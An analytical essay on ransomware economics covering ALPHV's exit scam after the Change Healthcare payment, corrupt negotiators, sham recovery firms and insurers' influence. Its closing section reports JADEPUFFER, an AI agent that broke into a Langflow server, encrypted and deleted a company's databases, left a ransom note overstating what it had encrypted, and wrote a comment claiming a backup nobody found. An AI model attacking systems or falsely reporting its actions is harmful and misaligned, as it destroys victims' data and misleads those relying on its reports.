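Coveware has advised its clients since 2020 not to pay for deletion. In 2025 it said such payments have "de minimis to zero utility", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Its clients may therefore pay less often than other victims. However, payment also fell among GuidePoint Security's clients. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of GuidePoint's 29 negotiation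 clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, compared with half of 18 clients a year earlier. The number of payers fell from nine to about six, so chance could account for a good part of the change.

Victims also have fewer familiar names to judge by. In the third quarter of 2026, no gang accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. An established gang has a record of how it negotiates and what it publishes, but a lone attacker may have none.

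Yet a few victims still pay very large sums. The Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang also known as Luna Moth, steals files from law firms without encrypting anything. It phones staff, posing as IT support, and sometimes sends people into the offices. In October 2026 an unknown person published thousands of the group's internal messages. They record roughly $200 million in settlements from dozens of firms, according to *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026). *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) gives the total as $207 million from 27 firms in six months, an average of nearly $8 million each.

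These figures come from the gang itself, and the messages also contain boasts and abandoned plans. But Chainalysis linked cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group. Coveware had already reported that the average ransom in its data jumped to $1.9 million in the second quarter, which it attributed largely to payments by law firms. The median that quarter was only $150,000.

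Law firms have close to the strongest case for paying, since they hold other people's secrets and depend on a reputation for discretion. One firm first offered $100,000, which the gang mocked as "missing a zero", and the records end with a contract for $6 million. Another firm told the gang that its executives had approved $1 million, but that it wanted proof that every digital and physical copy had been destroyed. It cited LockBit's failure to delete the data of victims who had paid. The firm was still prepared to pay, even though it knew about these broken promises and no gang could give the proof it wanted.

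The leak then identified several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret. The gang hadn't published or sold their files, but it had kept a record of their payments, which somebody took. Coveware expects some gangs to respond to such failures, and to falling payment rates, by returning to simpler forms of disruption with more predictable results.

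## ALPHV and Change Healthcare: exit scams and new names

Ransomware operators make promises to both their affiliates and their victims, and breaking a promise to one can break a promise to the other. In March 2024 the operators of ALPHV, a Russia-based gang also known as BlackCat, apparently cheated the affiliate behind their largest known attack. The victim had just paid the operators $22 million, and within weeks it faced a second demand over the same data.

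### The attack and the payment

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handles nearly 40% of the country's medical claims, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that criminals used a compromised login to enter Change Healthcare's network on 12 February 2024, copied data, and encrypted its systems nine days later (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). He said the decision to pay the ransom was his and one of the hardest he had ever made.

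A cryptocurrency address linked to ALPHV received 350 bitcoin on 1 March. UnitedHealth later said it had paid to protect patients' data from disclosure. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo *Hearing on the February 21, 2024, cyberattack on Change Healthcare* (2024), the payment reportedly also bought a decryption key. Witty's testimony describes engineers rebuilding the network from the ground up and doesn't mention a key, so it is unclear how much the key helped.

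### The complaint, the false notice and the second demand

ALPHV's leak site went offline on the day the ransom arrived. Two days later, someone using the name Notchy posted on Ramp, a Russian-language forum for ransomware criminals, claiming to be the affiliate behind the attack. Notchy said ALPHV had kept the whole ransom and suspended Notchy's account. Notchy also warned that Change's data was "still with us" (Krebs on Security, 2024).

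A notice then appeared on ALPHV's site announcing that police had seized it. Fabian Wosar of the security firm Emsisoft examined the page's code and found that somebody had copied it from the notice of a real seizure in December. The US Justice Department, Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency denied involvement, according to The Record's *Europol, DOJ, NCA deny involvement in recent AlphV/BlackCat ‘shutdown’*. On 5 March ALPHV's representative on Ramp blamed "the feds", announced that the gang was closing and said it was selling its source code. The asking price was $5 million, according to *More woes for Change Healthcare and patients* (2024). The forum administrator handling Notchy's complaint banned ALPHV and called the affair an exit scam, which means closing a criminal business while keeping money owed to partners or customers.

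On 8 April a new gang called RansomHub demanded its own payment from Change. It threatened to sell the data to the highest bidder (SC Media, *Change Healthcare breach data may be in hands of new ransomware group*). A week later it published files that included patients' billing records, according to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2024). It then offered to remove individual insurers' data from the sale if they paid. UnitedHealth Group (2024) acknowledged that 22 screenshots, some containing health information, had been online for about a week.

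RansomHub probably got the data from Notchy. Change found no sign of a second break-in, and RansomHub's administrators told researchers that former ALPHV affiliates were joining them, SecurityWeek reported. But no public record confirms how RansomHub got the data, or whether UnitedHealth paid again. At a hearing on 1 May, the chair of the House committee asked Witty whether he could say that the hackers he had paid had kept no copies, and Witty said he could not.

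The $22 million gave ALPHV's operators, but not Notchy, a reason to stay quiet. Even an affiliate who has received 90% of a ransom might leak the data, but Notchy had received nothing and could earn money from the attack only by using the data again.

### What the operators gained by cheating

ALPHV's recruitment advertisement, translated by the security company Group-IB, promised affiliates 80% of a ransom up to $1.5 million, 85% up to $3 million and 90% above that. The operators' normal cut of Change's payment would therefore have been $2.2 million. By keeping everything, they gained another $19.8 million, or $17.6 million if the 80% rate applied. Wosar thought they were withholding many other commissions at the same time, in which case they gained more.

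ALPHV's operators ruined their name by stealing Notchy's $19.8 million share, which was worth at least seven months of their normal income. ALPHV started recruiting in December 2021, and the FBI estimated that its affiliates had collected nearly $300 million by September 2023, or about $13.6 million a month. A 20% cut would have given the operators about $2.7 million a month. They probably earned less, because they took a smaller cut of large ransoms.

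By the repeated-game argument, the operators should keep their word only if honest business in the future is worth more than that. Suppose that the brand has a probability *h* of coming to an end each month, whatever the operators do, and that they otherwise value future money as highly as money today. They can then expect (1 − h)/h further months of income. Honesty pays if

2.7 × (1 − h)/h ≥ 19.8,

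which requires *h* to be no more than about 12%. At 5% a month, the future is worth $51 million and the operators should pay Notchy. At 20% a month, it is worth less than $11 million and they should take the money.

ALPHV had good reason to expect that it would not be able to operate for long. In December 2023 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had gained access to the gang's network, seized several of its websites and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. The State Department then offered up to $15 million for information about the gang, according to Bitdefender's *US State Department offers up to $15 million for information on ALPHV/Blackcat*.

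The police raid also made each remaining month less valuable to the operators. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that ALPHV tried to keep its affiliates by promising them 90% of ransoms and permission to attack hospitals. If the operators' cut fell from 20% to 10% and ransoms stayed the same, their monthly income would fall to about $1.4 million. Staying honest would then earn them more than cheating only if the monthly risk of closure, which the raid had raised, were below about 6%, half of the earlier limit.

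Such a gang can deal honestly for a long time before it receives a ransom large enough to be worth stealing. Three Americans who attacked companies with ALPHV's software in 2023 agreed to give the operators 20%, and received their 80% of a roughly $1.2 million ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Stealing the affiliates' share would have gained the operators $960,000, or about 11 days' income. ALPHV's record of paying affiliates on ransoms of this size was poor evidence of what it would do with a $22 million ransom.

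The calculation leaves out the operators' costs and assumes that cheating ends their careers. If they can reopen under another name, they lose much less. Suppose that starting again costs them six months' income, or about $16 million. Stealing $19.8 million would then be profitable even if the police had never acted against them.

The operators said they had been trying to fix a problem with the transfer and had told Notchy to wait. That could explain a delayed commission, but not the copied seizure notice.

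### Deposits, arbitration and public complaints

Affiliates are better placed than victims to punish a gang that cheats. They know exactly what the gang owes them and use the same forums as the people the gang wants to recruit, while victims usually want to keep the attack quiet and hope never to deal with a ransomware gang again. The HIPAA Journal reported that Notchy's complaint appeared two days after the payment and ended by warning other affiliates to stop working with ALPHV.

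Such complaints can lead to compensation on some forums. A gang can leave a deposit with the administrators, who may use it to pay partners if the gang doesn't. REvil, one of the leading gangs of the time, deposited about $1 million in bitcoin while recruiting in 2020. When DarkSide closed in May 2021 after the Colonial Pipeline attack, several unpaid affiliates made claims against its forum deposit of 22 bitcoin, worth somewhat under $1 million. Gangs also want deposits from applicants they don't know. ALPHV and LockBit were among those that asked non-Russian speakers for one, according to Tempest, a Brazilian security company.

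A deposit is a commitment device of the kind Schelling had in mind, but it deters only thefts up to roughly its own size. A $1 million deposit could secure the affiliates' share of a $1.2 million ransom, but it would cover only about a twentieth of what Notchy lost. Beyond the deposit, a forum can do little except ban the gang, and a gang that is closing anyway no longer needs its account.

Operators can also cheat without closing, if affiliates don't notice. In 2021 researchers and disgruntled affiliates reported that REvil's operators had a hidden channel into negotiations, which let them take over a conversation with a victim, settle, and keep the entire ransom. Meanwhile, the affiliate saw the victim apparently give up. Most victims never pay, so the affiliate had no obvious reason to be suspicious. Allan Liska of Recorded Future, quoted by The Record, confirmed only that REvil had been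 caught taking affiliates' ransoms.

The simplest way for an affiliate to avoid being cheated is to collect the ransom first. LockBit already allowed this, and RansomHub recruited on similar terms, with affiliates passing 10% to the operators. The operators then risk being cheated instead, but they stand to lose a much smaller share of each ransom than an affiliate would.

These arrangements protect criminals from each other and help victims only indirectly. A forum administrator could rule that ALPHV owed Notchy money, but no administrator would hear a complaint from Change Healthcare that its data was for sale again. The ruling may have made things worse for Change Healthcare, since it confirmed to Notchy that ALPHV would not pay.

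### DarkSide, BlackMatter and ALPHV

ALPHV's operators had probably used other names before. DarkSide closed in May 2021, and a gang called BlackMatter appeared that July. BlackMatter closed in November, blaming pressure from the authorities, and ALPHV began advertising for affiliates the following month. Group-IB thinks the same criminals may have regrouped as ALPHV. In an April 2022 alert, the FBI linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to DarkSide and BlackMatter.

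Investigators connect an old name with a new one in several ways. They compare the programs' code, which is how Wosar linked BlackMatter to DarkSide. They follow ransoms through the blockchain to see whether two gangs send money to the same places. They also look for shared servers, forum accounts, writing habits and specialised tools. Group-IB found that some of ALPHV's affiliates copied data with ExMatter, a program that BlackMatter's affiliates had already used.

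Shared tools are weak evidence about who runs a gang, because affiliates take their tools with them when they move. Code is also less reliable than evidence about people and money, because it can hide a real link between gangs or suggest a false one. ALPHV's developers wrote their program from scratch in a different programming language, so comparing the code would not have tied it closely to BlackMatter. Six months after ALPHV closed, ransomware called Cicada3301 appeared, written in the same language as ALPHV's and with similar features, and some analysts suspect that it is ALPHV under a new name. But ALPHV had put its source code up for sale, so Cicada3301 could equally be the work of a buyer.

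### What a new name costs

Gangs usually rebrand under pressure, after sanctions, arrests, or the seizure of servers or cryptocurrency, according to *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2023). Rebranding frees a gang from the legal risk attached to its old name, but victims who look up the new name find no record of working decryptors or kept promises.

Evil Corp, a Russian group, had strong reason to accept that loss. After the US Treasury sanctioned it in December 2019, American companies that paid it could face penalties even if they did not know whom they were paying. Insurers and negotiators had to refuse such payments. Researchers have since linked Evil Corp to a series of ransomware names, including WastedLocker, Hades, Phoenix CryptoLocker and Macaw.

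A gang under sanctions can earn more under an unknown name than under a trusted one. Suppose that a working key is worth $3 million to a victim, who is 95% sure that a well-known gang will deliver it. If sanctions make paying that gang a legal risk that the victim would give up $2 million to avoid, the victim will pay at most $850,000 (95% of $3 million, less $2 million). The same victim would pay an unknown, unsanctioned gang up to $1.8 million, even if it seemed only 60% likely to deliver. The gang can charge more under a new name as long as victims think it more than about 28% likely to deliver.

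Phoenix CryptoLocker's revenue suggests that victims will pay a group whose name has almost no history. Cong and colleagues cite a Chainalysis estimate that it collected about $55 million in 2021, not far behind DarkSide's $70 million. Much of Phoenix CryptoLocker's total probably came from one very large payment by an insurance company, so it doesn't show that most victims trusted the name.

Evil Corp's members later gained both victims' trust and legal cover by attacking companies as affiliates of LockBit, an established brand that was not yet under sanctions. In October 2024 British police publicly identified a senior member of Evil Corp as a LockBit affiliate, which removed much of the cover. When investigators link a gang's new name to its old one, the old legal risk carries over. Victims may also learn that the supposedly unknown gang has a long record of delivering keys.

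Hunters International moved to a new name in a more orderly way. It appeared in late 2023 with much of the code of Hive, a gang that the FBI had disrupted that January. It denied being Hive under another name and said it had bought the code. In January 2025 its operators started World Leaks, which steals data without encrypting anything. In July they announced that Hunters International was closing and offered its past victims free decryption keys.

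Giving away the keys was almost the opposite of ALPHV's exit, but it probably lost the gang little money, since few victims who had refused to pay for months were likely to change their minds. It also did little for World Leaks' credibility, because a record of supplying keys is evidence that a gang can and will decrypt files, whereas World Leaks sells only a promise not to publish stolen data.

A gang that changes its name to escape sanctions can still tell trusted affiliates who it is. ALPHV's operators cannot do this so easily, because they robbed their affiliates. If they have returned, they had to build trust from nothing with both affiliates and victims, or find recruits who didn't know about their past.

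### The rise of lone operators

LockBit's reputation collapsed and ALPHV exited within a few weeks of each other, leaving affiliates without the two largest brands. RansomHub, which took in some of those affiliates, went offline in April 2025. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends*, based on hundreds of Coveware's cases, reports that during 2025 a gang's name, software and opening demand explained less and less about how a case ended.

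Criminals working alone or in very small groups accounted for 13% of cases in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as the largest gang, INC Ransom, according to Coveware's *The Asymmetry of Speed*. Their share rose to 17% in the second quarter, Veeam reports. The category combines many unrelated attackers, so no single one was as active as a large gang.

An affiliate who has seen what happened to Notchy has a reason to work alone, since nobody else can then take the ransom. But Coveware's figures don't show how many lone operators are former affiliates. Others may be beginners, or may have started alone because they didn't need a brand's ransomware to steal data.

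Fewer people are likely to hold copies of the data when an extortionist works alone than when a gang is involved, so a sincere promise to delete it would be easier to keep. But a lone extortionist usually has no forum deposit, no gang operators who can expel him and no valuable name to lose. He may also exaggerate what he has stolen or promise a recovery he can't deliver. Ray Umerley of Coveware recommends moving more slowly in these cases, checking samples and testing each claim before reacting to a deadline.

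Most of the money still seems to go to gangs that encrypt files. According to Coveware, such gangs accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases that ended in payment in the first quarter of 2026, while lone operators tended to rely on stolen data alone. The disruption that encryption causes may explain this difference as much as the gangs' reputations do. Coveware also warns that a second demand over the same data can take months or even a year to arrive. By then a lone operator may be using a different name, and the victim may be unable to tell whether the new demand comes from the person it paid.

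## DigitalMint and the brokers: negotiators and insurers as keepers of criminals' records

A gang's record can influence a victim only if the victim can learn about it. A company facing its first ransomware attack has no experience to go by and may have only days to decide. It can look the gang up online, but the evidence there is lopsided. Leak sites list victims who refused to pay, so anyone can see that a gang carries out its threats. Victims who paid are usually missing from these sites, and few of them announce what they got in return.

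### Who knows what a gang has done before

Victims depend on people who have dealt with many attacks, and negotiation firms know the most about prices. According to the *Factual Proffer* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of Florida, 2026), a statement of facts agreed between prosecutors and the negotiator Angelo Martino, his employer, DigitalMint, gave him details of each attack, the ransom demand and usually the client's insurance cover and bargaining strategy. The firm and the client typically received copies of his chats with the gang. A firm that keeps these records can work out how far a gang normally lowers its price and how it reacts to delay.

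Incident responders, who rebuild the network, learn whether the decryptor works and how much data it restores. Both they and negotiators may hear from a client again if stolen data surfaces after payment. Insurers see the bills, including those from cases that different negotiators handled. Police miss many attacks because victims don't report them, but they can sometimes look inside a gang's systems, as they did with LockBit. They can also provide decryption tools, so that victims don't have to rely on a gang's promise to restore their data. The FBI's tool for ALPHV's victims saved about $99 million in ransoms, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

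These records affect which gangs get paid, since firms such as Coveware steer clients away from known cheats. They also affect how much a reliable gang can charge. Suppose a working key is worth $1 million to a company that knows nothing about its attacker and thinks it has an even chance of receiving one. The company should pay no more than $500,000. If its negotiator's files show that the gang delivered a key in 19 of its last 20 cases, the limit rises to about $950,000. The gang's reputation is worth up to $450,000 in this case, although the gang neither keeps the files nor pays for them.

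The client can use the same files to avoid paying that much, because they also show what the gang has settled for in the past, but the client has to trust the person who reads them.

### The negotiator who worked for both sides

Martino began secretly helping ALPHV in April 2023. The gang gave each victim a web page with a chat window, which Martino used openly on his clients' behalf. He also told the gang his clients' insurance limits and negotiating positions through a second chat, which only he and the gang could see, and through a separate messaging service. The gang gave him a share of the ransoms.

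One client was a hospitality company that an ALPHV affiliate attacked in September 2023. In the hidden chat, Martino told the gang that the insurer was "only approving small amounts". He said to keep refusing his offers until he found out the most the insurer would pay. He also advised the gang to search the stolen files for the company's insurance policy and mention the insurer by name.

In the chat that his client could read, Martino pleaded that $17 million would put the company out of business and offered $1 million. On his advice, the gang replied that it knew how much the company could pay and told it to contact its insurer. Martino then told the gang that the client badly needed the decryptor and suggested threatening to delete it.

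The company paid about $16.5 million, or 97% of the figure in Martino's plea. Settlements can be far lower than the opening demand, as in Hack and Wu's transcript. Nobody can say how much Martino added to the payment, since the company might have paid a large ransom anyway. The Insurer's *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* notes that the charging document doesn't give the original demand for any of the five clients he betrayed.

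Still, the gang had a clear reason to pay him. A gang that turns down $1 million normally risks getting nothing, because it can't tell a poor victim from a rich one pretending to be poor. Suppose nine companies could pay at most $2 million each and a tenth, which is well insured, could pay $16 million. If the gang has to set one price for all ten, its best choice is $2 million, which brings in $20 million. If it knows each company's limit, it can collect $34 million, and the extra $14 million all comes from the well-insured company.

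Martino's advice also made the gang's claims more believable. A company that reads "we know how much you can pay" may suspect a bluff, but a message that also names its insurer suggests that the gang does know. The gang had stolen the company's files and could have found the name there, so the company had no reason to suspect its own negotiator.

The five clients paid $75.25 million in total:

| Client | Ransom paid |
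|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $26.8 million |
| Financial services company | $25.7 million |
| Hospitality company | $16.5 million |
| Retail company | $6.1 million |
| Medical company | $0.2 million |

The saved chats could not have exposed the corrupt negotiator, because they left out his hidden conversation with the gang. Anyone who read them later would have seen a well-prepared gang that conceded little, and might have advised the next victim to offer more. If ransoms depend partly on recent settlements, as they did in Somali piracy, a corrupt negotiator can raise ransoms for victims he never meets by giving a gang an undeserved reputation for toughness.

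### Responders who became attackers

Martino also carried out attacks himself. In May 2023 he obtained an ALPHV affiliate account and shared it with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, an incident response manager at the security firm Sygnia. They were the three Americans who paid ALPHV its 20% share of a ransom.

That ransom, worth about $1.27 million, came from a medical device company. The men attacked at least four other victims, including a drone manufacturer and a doctor's office, from which they demanded $5 million. All four refused to pay. The Justice Department said the men caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office.

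Three professionals who knew how victims think got one payment from five attacks, while all five clients Martino informed on made payments. The comparison may overstate the value of his information, since prosecutors may have picked out those clients because they paid. Still, it suggests that expertise alone was not enough to make a threat work when the attackers could not see the victim's finances.

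Goldberg and Martin each pleaded guilty in December 2025 to one count of conspiring to obstruct commerce by extortion, and a federal judge in Florida sentenced each of them to four years in prison at the end of April 2026. Martino pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy in April and was sentenced to 70 months in July. Authorities have seized about $10 million of his assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat.

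Prosecutors have not accused DigitalMint of knowing about the crimes. The company fired Martino the day after the Justice Department told it of the investigation in April 2025, according to CyberScoop. DigitalMint said it had run background checks and that he had deliberately hidden his conduct. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that the company would not discuss whether it had refunded the clients.

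In October 2026 the FBI arrested Edward Dubrovsky, an executive associated with the Canadian negotiation firm CyberSteward, on extortion and conspiracy charges. *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the arrest was part of an investigation into ShinyHunters, a group that steals corporate data and threatens to publish it. Sources told Krebs for *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026) that investigators had identified executives at two negotiation firms with unusually close ties to the group, and that one of these executives had helped run its extortion site. No court has yet tested these allegations.

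### Recovery firms accused of secretly paying

RansomwareHelp, a Florida company, urged victims on its website not to pay criminals and claimed a success rate of over 99% in recovering files with its own decryption tools. In November 2026 a federal grand jury in Rhode Island charged the company's co-founder, Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, with wire fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks* (2026), he had no such tools and allegedly bought keys from the gangs, then charged his customers more than he had paid.

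The FBI had tested the company in June by playing both the victim and the gang. *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud* (Krebs, 2026) summarises the indictment's account of what followed. Palacio asked the fictitious gang for its lowest price, and the agents said 0.2 bitcoin, worth about $13,000 at the time. Less than two days later he told the fictitious victim that the diagnosis had gone well and that decryption would cost $13,260. He then bargained the gang down to about $6,000 without passing on the saving. With a diagnostic fee, the victim's bill came to $16,010.

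Paul Ihme, co-founder of the security firm Soteria, told Krebs about an earlier customer, a small accounting firm that LockBit attacked in 2024. RansomwareHelp quoted it $438,880. Ihme found only one copy of the ransom note, in a backup, although gangs usually leave one on every machine they lock. He thinks RansomwareHelp used its remote access to delete the others so the client couldn't contact LockBit itself. When he opened the chat, somebody had been negotiating there for days and had begged LockBit not to tell the victim. LockBit lost patience with the delay and threatened to raise its price by $100,000 a day. The accounting firm eventually hired an established negotiator and paid about half of RansomwareHelp's quote.

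Prosecutors made similar allegations in October against Zohar Pinhasi, the owner of another Florida firm, MonsterCloud. Dudley (2026), in *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*, notes that ProPublica reported on the firm's secret payments as early as 2019. The Justice Department's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026) alleges that Pinhasi charged clients more than $19 million and paid gangs more than $8 million. In one case he allegedly paid about $8,200 for a key and charged the client about $150,000.

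Neither man has been convicted. If the charges are true, these firms also distorted what victims know about gangs. Customers would credit the firm's technology if they got their files back and blame it if they didn't, and might never learn that a gang had kept its word or sold a bad key.

The alleged scheme is also weak, indirect evidence that decryptors usually worked. A firm that promises recovery and secretly buys keys would soon run out of satisfied customers if gangs regularly took its money and sent nothing, and MonsterCloud allegedly bought keys secretly for years. The evidence is weak because the firm could have collected its fees even when the key failed, and an unhappy customer would not have known whom to warn others about.

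### Ransom Busters

In August 2026 the security firm GuidePoint reported that several companies had received emails from "Ransom Busters LTD" offering help. The sender claimed to have spent more than three years breaking into gangs' servers. It told each company that it had found the company's stolen data on one of these servers and could delete every copy and unlock the encrypted files. It wanted between $20,000 and $60,000 for the deletion.

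The emails arrived before the attacks were public. GuidePoint Security's *Beware the Ransomware Rescuer* reports that the sender could prove access to exactly the data the original attacker held. This proof made the offer more convincing, but it is also what one would expect if the sender were the original attacker.

The story was possible, since somebody does seem to have hacked the Icarus gang in June. But GuidePoint Security compared two of the break-ins and found that in both, the intruder had created an account with the same password and used a computer with the same name. A single gang might give all its affiliates identical equipment, but GuidePoint thought this less likely because Ransom Busters had turned up in attacks under several brands, including DragonForce and Anubis. It concluded with moderate confidence that Ransom Busters was one affiliate who worked for several gangs and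 was diverting their ransoms to himself.

The price fits this explanation only in part. An affiliate with an 80% share would earn $120,000 from a ransom of $150,000, the median in Coveware's cases that spring, so even the highest Ransom Busters fee would be a poor substitute. The fee makes more sense as a second offer to victims who refuse to pay a gang. Some object to funding criminals, and others doubt the gang will delete anything. A rescuer who charges a modest fee seems to answer both objections. The operators get no share, the reverse of what ALPHV did to Notchy.

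Tech Newsday's *Warning* (2024) described two similar, earlier approaches investigated by the security firm Arctic Wolf, including one in October 2023 by a supposed researcher calling himself Ethical Side Group. In each case the victim would have been paying for the usual promise to delete the data, made by someone with even less of a track record than the gang.

### Do insurers encourage extortion?

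Insurers have more influence than any single negotiator because they often decide which response firms a victim can use and how much of the ransom they will reimburse. Critics say this money keeps extortion profitable. In Lake City, Florida, a case ProPublica covered in 2019, the city's insurer paid a ransom of about $460,000, and the city paid only $10,000. Paying can also be cheaper for an insurer than covering weeks of disruption. Payment encourages gangs, but other companies and their insurers bear most of the resulting cost.

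Defenders of cyber insurance reply that an insurer has its own money at stake and has seen many more cases than its client. It can insist on better security before selling a policy, send in competent responders after an attack, and refuse an excessive ransom.

Martino's messages support both sides. He told the gang to look for the client's policy, which shows how insurance can raise the ransom once criminals know about it. But he also complained that the client wanted to keep raising its offer and the insurer was holding it back, and he had no obvious reason to mislead his partners about this. The gang used inside help to overcome the insurer's efforts to restrain the client.

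More systematic evidence suggests that insurance affects the size of ransoms more than the decision to pay. Researchers for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, found no compelling evidence in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023) that insured victims were much more likely to pay than uninsured ones. In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Meurs and colleagues estimated from the 481 Dutch attacks they studied that insurance had no effect on how often victims paid, but that insured victims who did pay paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones.

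Claims data also suggest that insured companies do not pay automatically. Marsh, a large insurance broker, reported that its clients in the United States and Canada suffered 282 extortion attacks in 2023 and that 23% of them ended in payment. That is close to the rate in the Dutch cases, where a quarter of victims paid and most victims would have had no broker like Marsh.

The 2.8 figure is the strongest evidence for the critics, although it doesn't show why insured victims pay more. They may bargain less hard because the insurer is paying, or gangs may find the policy and demand more. For a gang, the effect is much the same as having richer victims. As with the pirates, larger ransoms also give a gang more reason to protect its reputation, so insurance may make extortion both more profitable and more reliable.

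### Why kidnap insurers coordinate better

Kidnap insurers faced the same temptation to overpay and largely overcame it, because the syndicates at Lloyd's share their case records and can exclude anyone who breaks the rules. Cyber insurers have no comparable system. The RUSI researchers found that they lacked clearly defined negotiation protocols and struggled to learn from past incidents. Many companies in many countries sell cyber cover, so a firm that ignored a common rule could stay in business without the others' cooperation. Many victims have no insurance and can agree to whatever price they like.

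Lawyers also make it harder for insurers to pool information. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers who manage a company's response to a breach often discourage written reports, because opponents might obtain them in a lawsuit.

In *The government behind insurance governance* (2023), Tom Baker, an American scholar of insurance law, and Anja Shortland compared ransomware with older insured crimes and argued that insurers' success in controlling such crimes has depended on state support. A kidnapper risks arrest whenever he moves a hostage or collects cash, whereas a ransomware gang can work entirely from a country that won't prosecute it.

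It is less clear how much shared records would change gangs' behaviour. In the worked example of the repeated game, a gang had reason to supply decryptors as long as cheating carried at least a 0.6% chance of ending all its future payments. If 20 insurers of equal size covered every victim and none shared its records, news of a bad key would reach only one later victim in 20. On average, this would cost the gang as much as a 5% chance of losing all its future payments. That is well above the 0.6% threshold, so even insurers that don't share records can give gangs a reason to deliver keys.

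In the example, deletion required a 4.8% chance, and the rough guess at the real figure was 2.5%. Without sharing, that estimate would fall to about 0.1%. Full sharing would only bring it back to 2.5%, since insurers can't share what none of them has discovered.

The larger benefit of sharing records would probably be lower ransoms. The consultant in Shortland's Mexican case could hold out because he knew the going rate for kidnappings nearby. A cyber insurer that has handled only a few cases against a new gang has no such figure, though its competitors may. A shared database would also be more useful to somebody like Martino, who could then tell a gang what every insurer had been willing to pay.

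## JADEPUFFER: an extortion run by an AI agent

A human extortionist usually knows whether he has the key or the data he is offering to sell. In late June 2026, an AI agent left a company a ransom demand for records that nobody could restore. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Clark (2026) described the case in *JADEPUFFER* on 1 July for the cloud security company Sysdig. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER and considers this the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

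The agent got in through an unpatched server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then moved to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, which the company's programs need to work together, and deleted the originals. It left its demand in a new table in the database, with a Bitcoin address and a contact email. Two minutes later it rewrote the demand to include the exact number of records. It also deleted whole databases.

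### The key, the backup and the Bitcoin address

The note implied that paying would restore the data. But the agent generated a random key, displayed it once as program output, and did not save or send it. Clark concluded that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. The agent evidently read the output of its other commands, so the key might survive in a log on the attacker's side, but there is no sign that anybody kept such a log.

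The note also claimed that the agent had encrypted customer data and personal information. In the code Sysdig captured, the agent encrypted only the configuration records and deleted the customer database, so even a working key would not have restored everything the note listed. A victim who asked for a sample decryption, as Hack and Wu advise, would probably have discovered the problem before paying.

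The agent's code contained another false or at least unsupported statement. Before deleting the databases, the agent wrote a comment saying it had already backed them up to a particular server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There* treats both the backup and the server's address as probable inventions by the model. However, the address may have been real. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Clark later stated in an interview that a person had provided a server for stolen data.

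The comment was in throwaway code, not the ransom note, so it probably wasn't a bluff aimed at the victim, but it could have misled the attacker. In the signalling game of Meurs and colleagues, a criminal always knows whether he copied the data. One who relies on an agent's report of what it did may not, and could sincerely offer to sell back databases that no longer exist anywhere.

The Bitcoin address in the demand matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, and therefore in the text that language models learn from. It is also a live wallet, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received. Somebody has moved every deposit out immediately, leaving a balance of zero.

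Sysdig offers two explanations for the address. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there by mistake. Or the agent's operator may have supplied an address that he controls and that happens to match the example. Sysdig can't tell which is right because it hasn't seen the agent's instructions.

The first reading seems much more likely. The chance of generating an already published Bitcoin address by luck is negligible, so the second reading requires that the operator already controlled the wallet in the documentation. Trend Micro states without qualification that the address was not the attacker's. Alternatively, the operator may have copied the example himself without understanding it.

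Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) argued that the extortion was bound to fail, even if a victim followed the instructions exactly. The victim could not have recovered the records, but the operator might still have made money. The text of the note that Sysdig reproduced does not include a price, so a victim would have had to write to the contact email to learn it, and the operator could have replied with a different Bitcoin address to collect the ransom.

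### ENCFORGE and the same email address

JADEPUFFER soon returned to the same Langflow server with better software. On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the agent now carried ENCFORGE, a purpose-built ransomware program that targets about 180 file types, many of which hold AI models or their training data. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding one such model at $75,000 to $500,000, which gives a victim without a backup good reason to pay.

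ENCFORGE is designed to allow recovery. Like most ransomware, it encrypts the encryption key with a public key built into the program. This corrects the worst fault of the first attack, but a sound design doesn't show that the decryptor works or that the operator would send it. The program can't send data out, and Sysdig saw no leak site, so the operator was selling only decryption.

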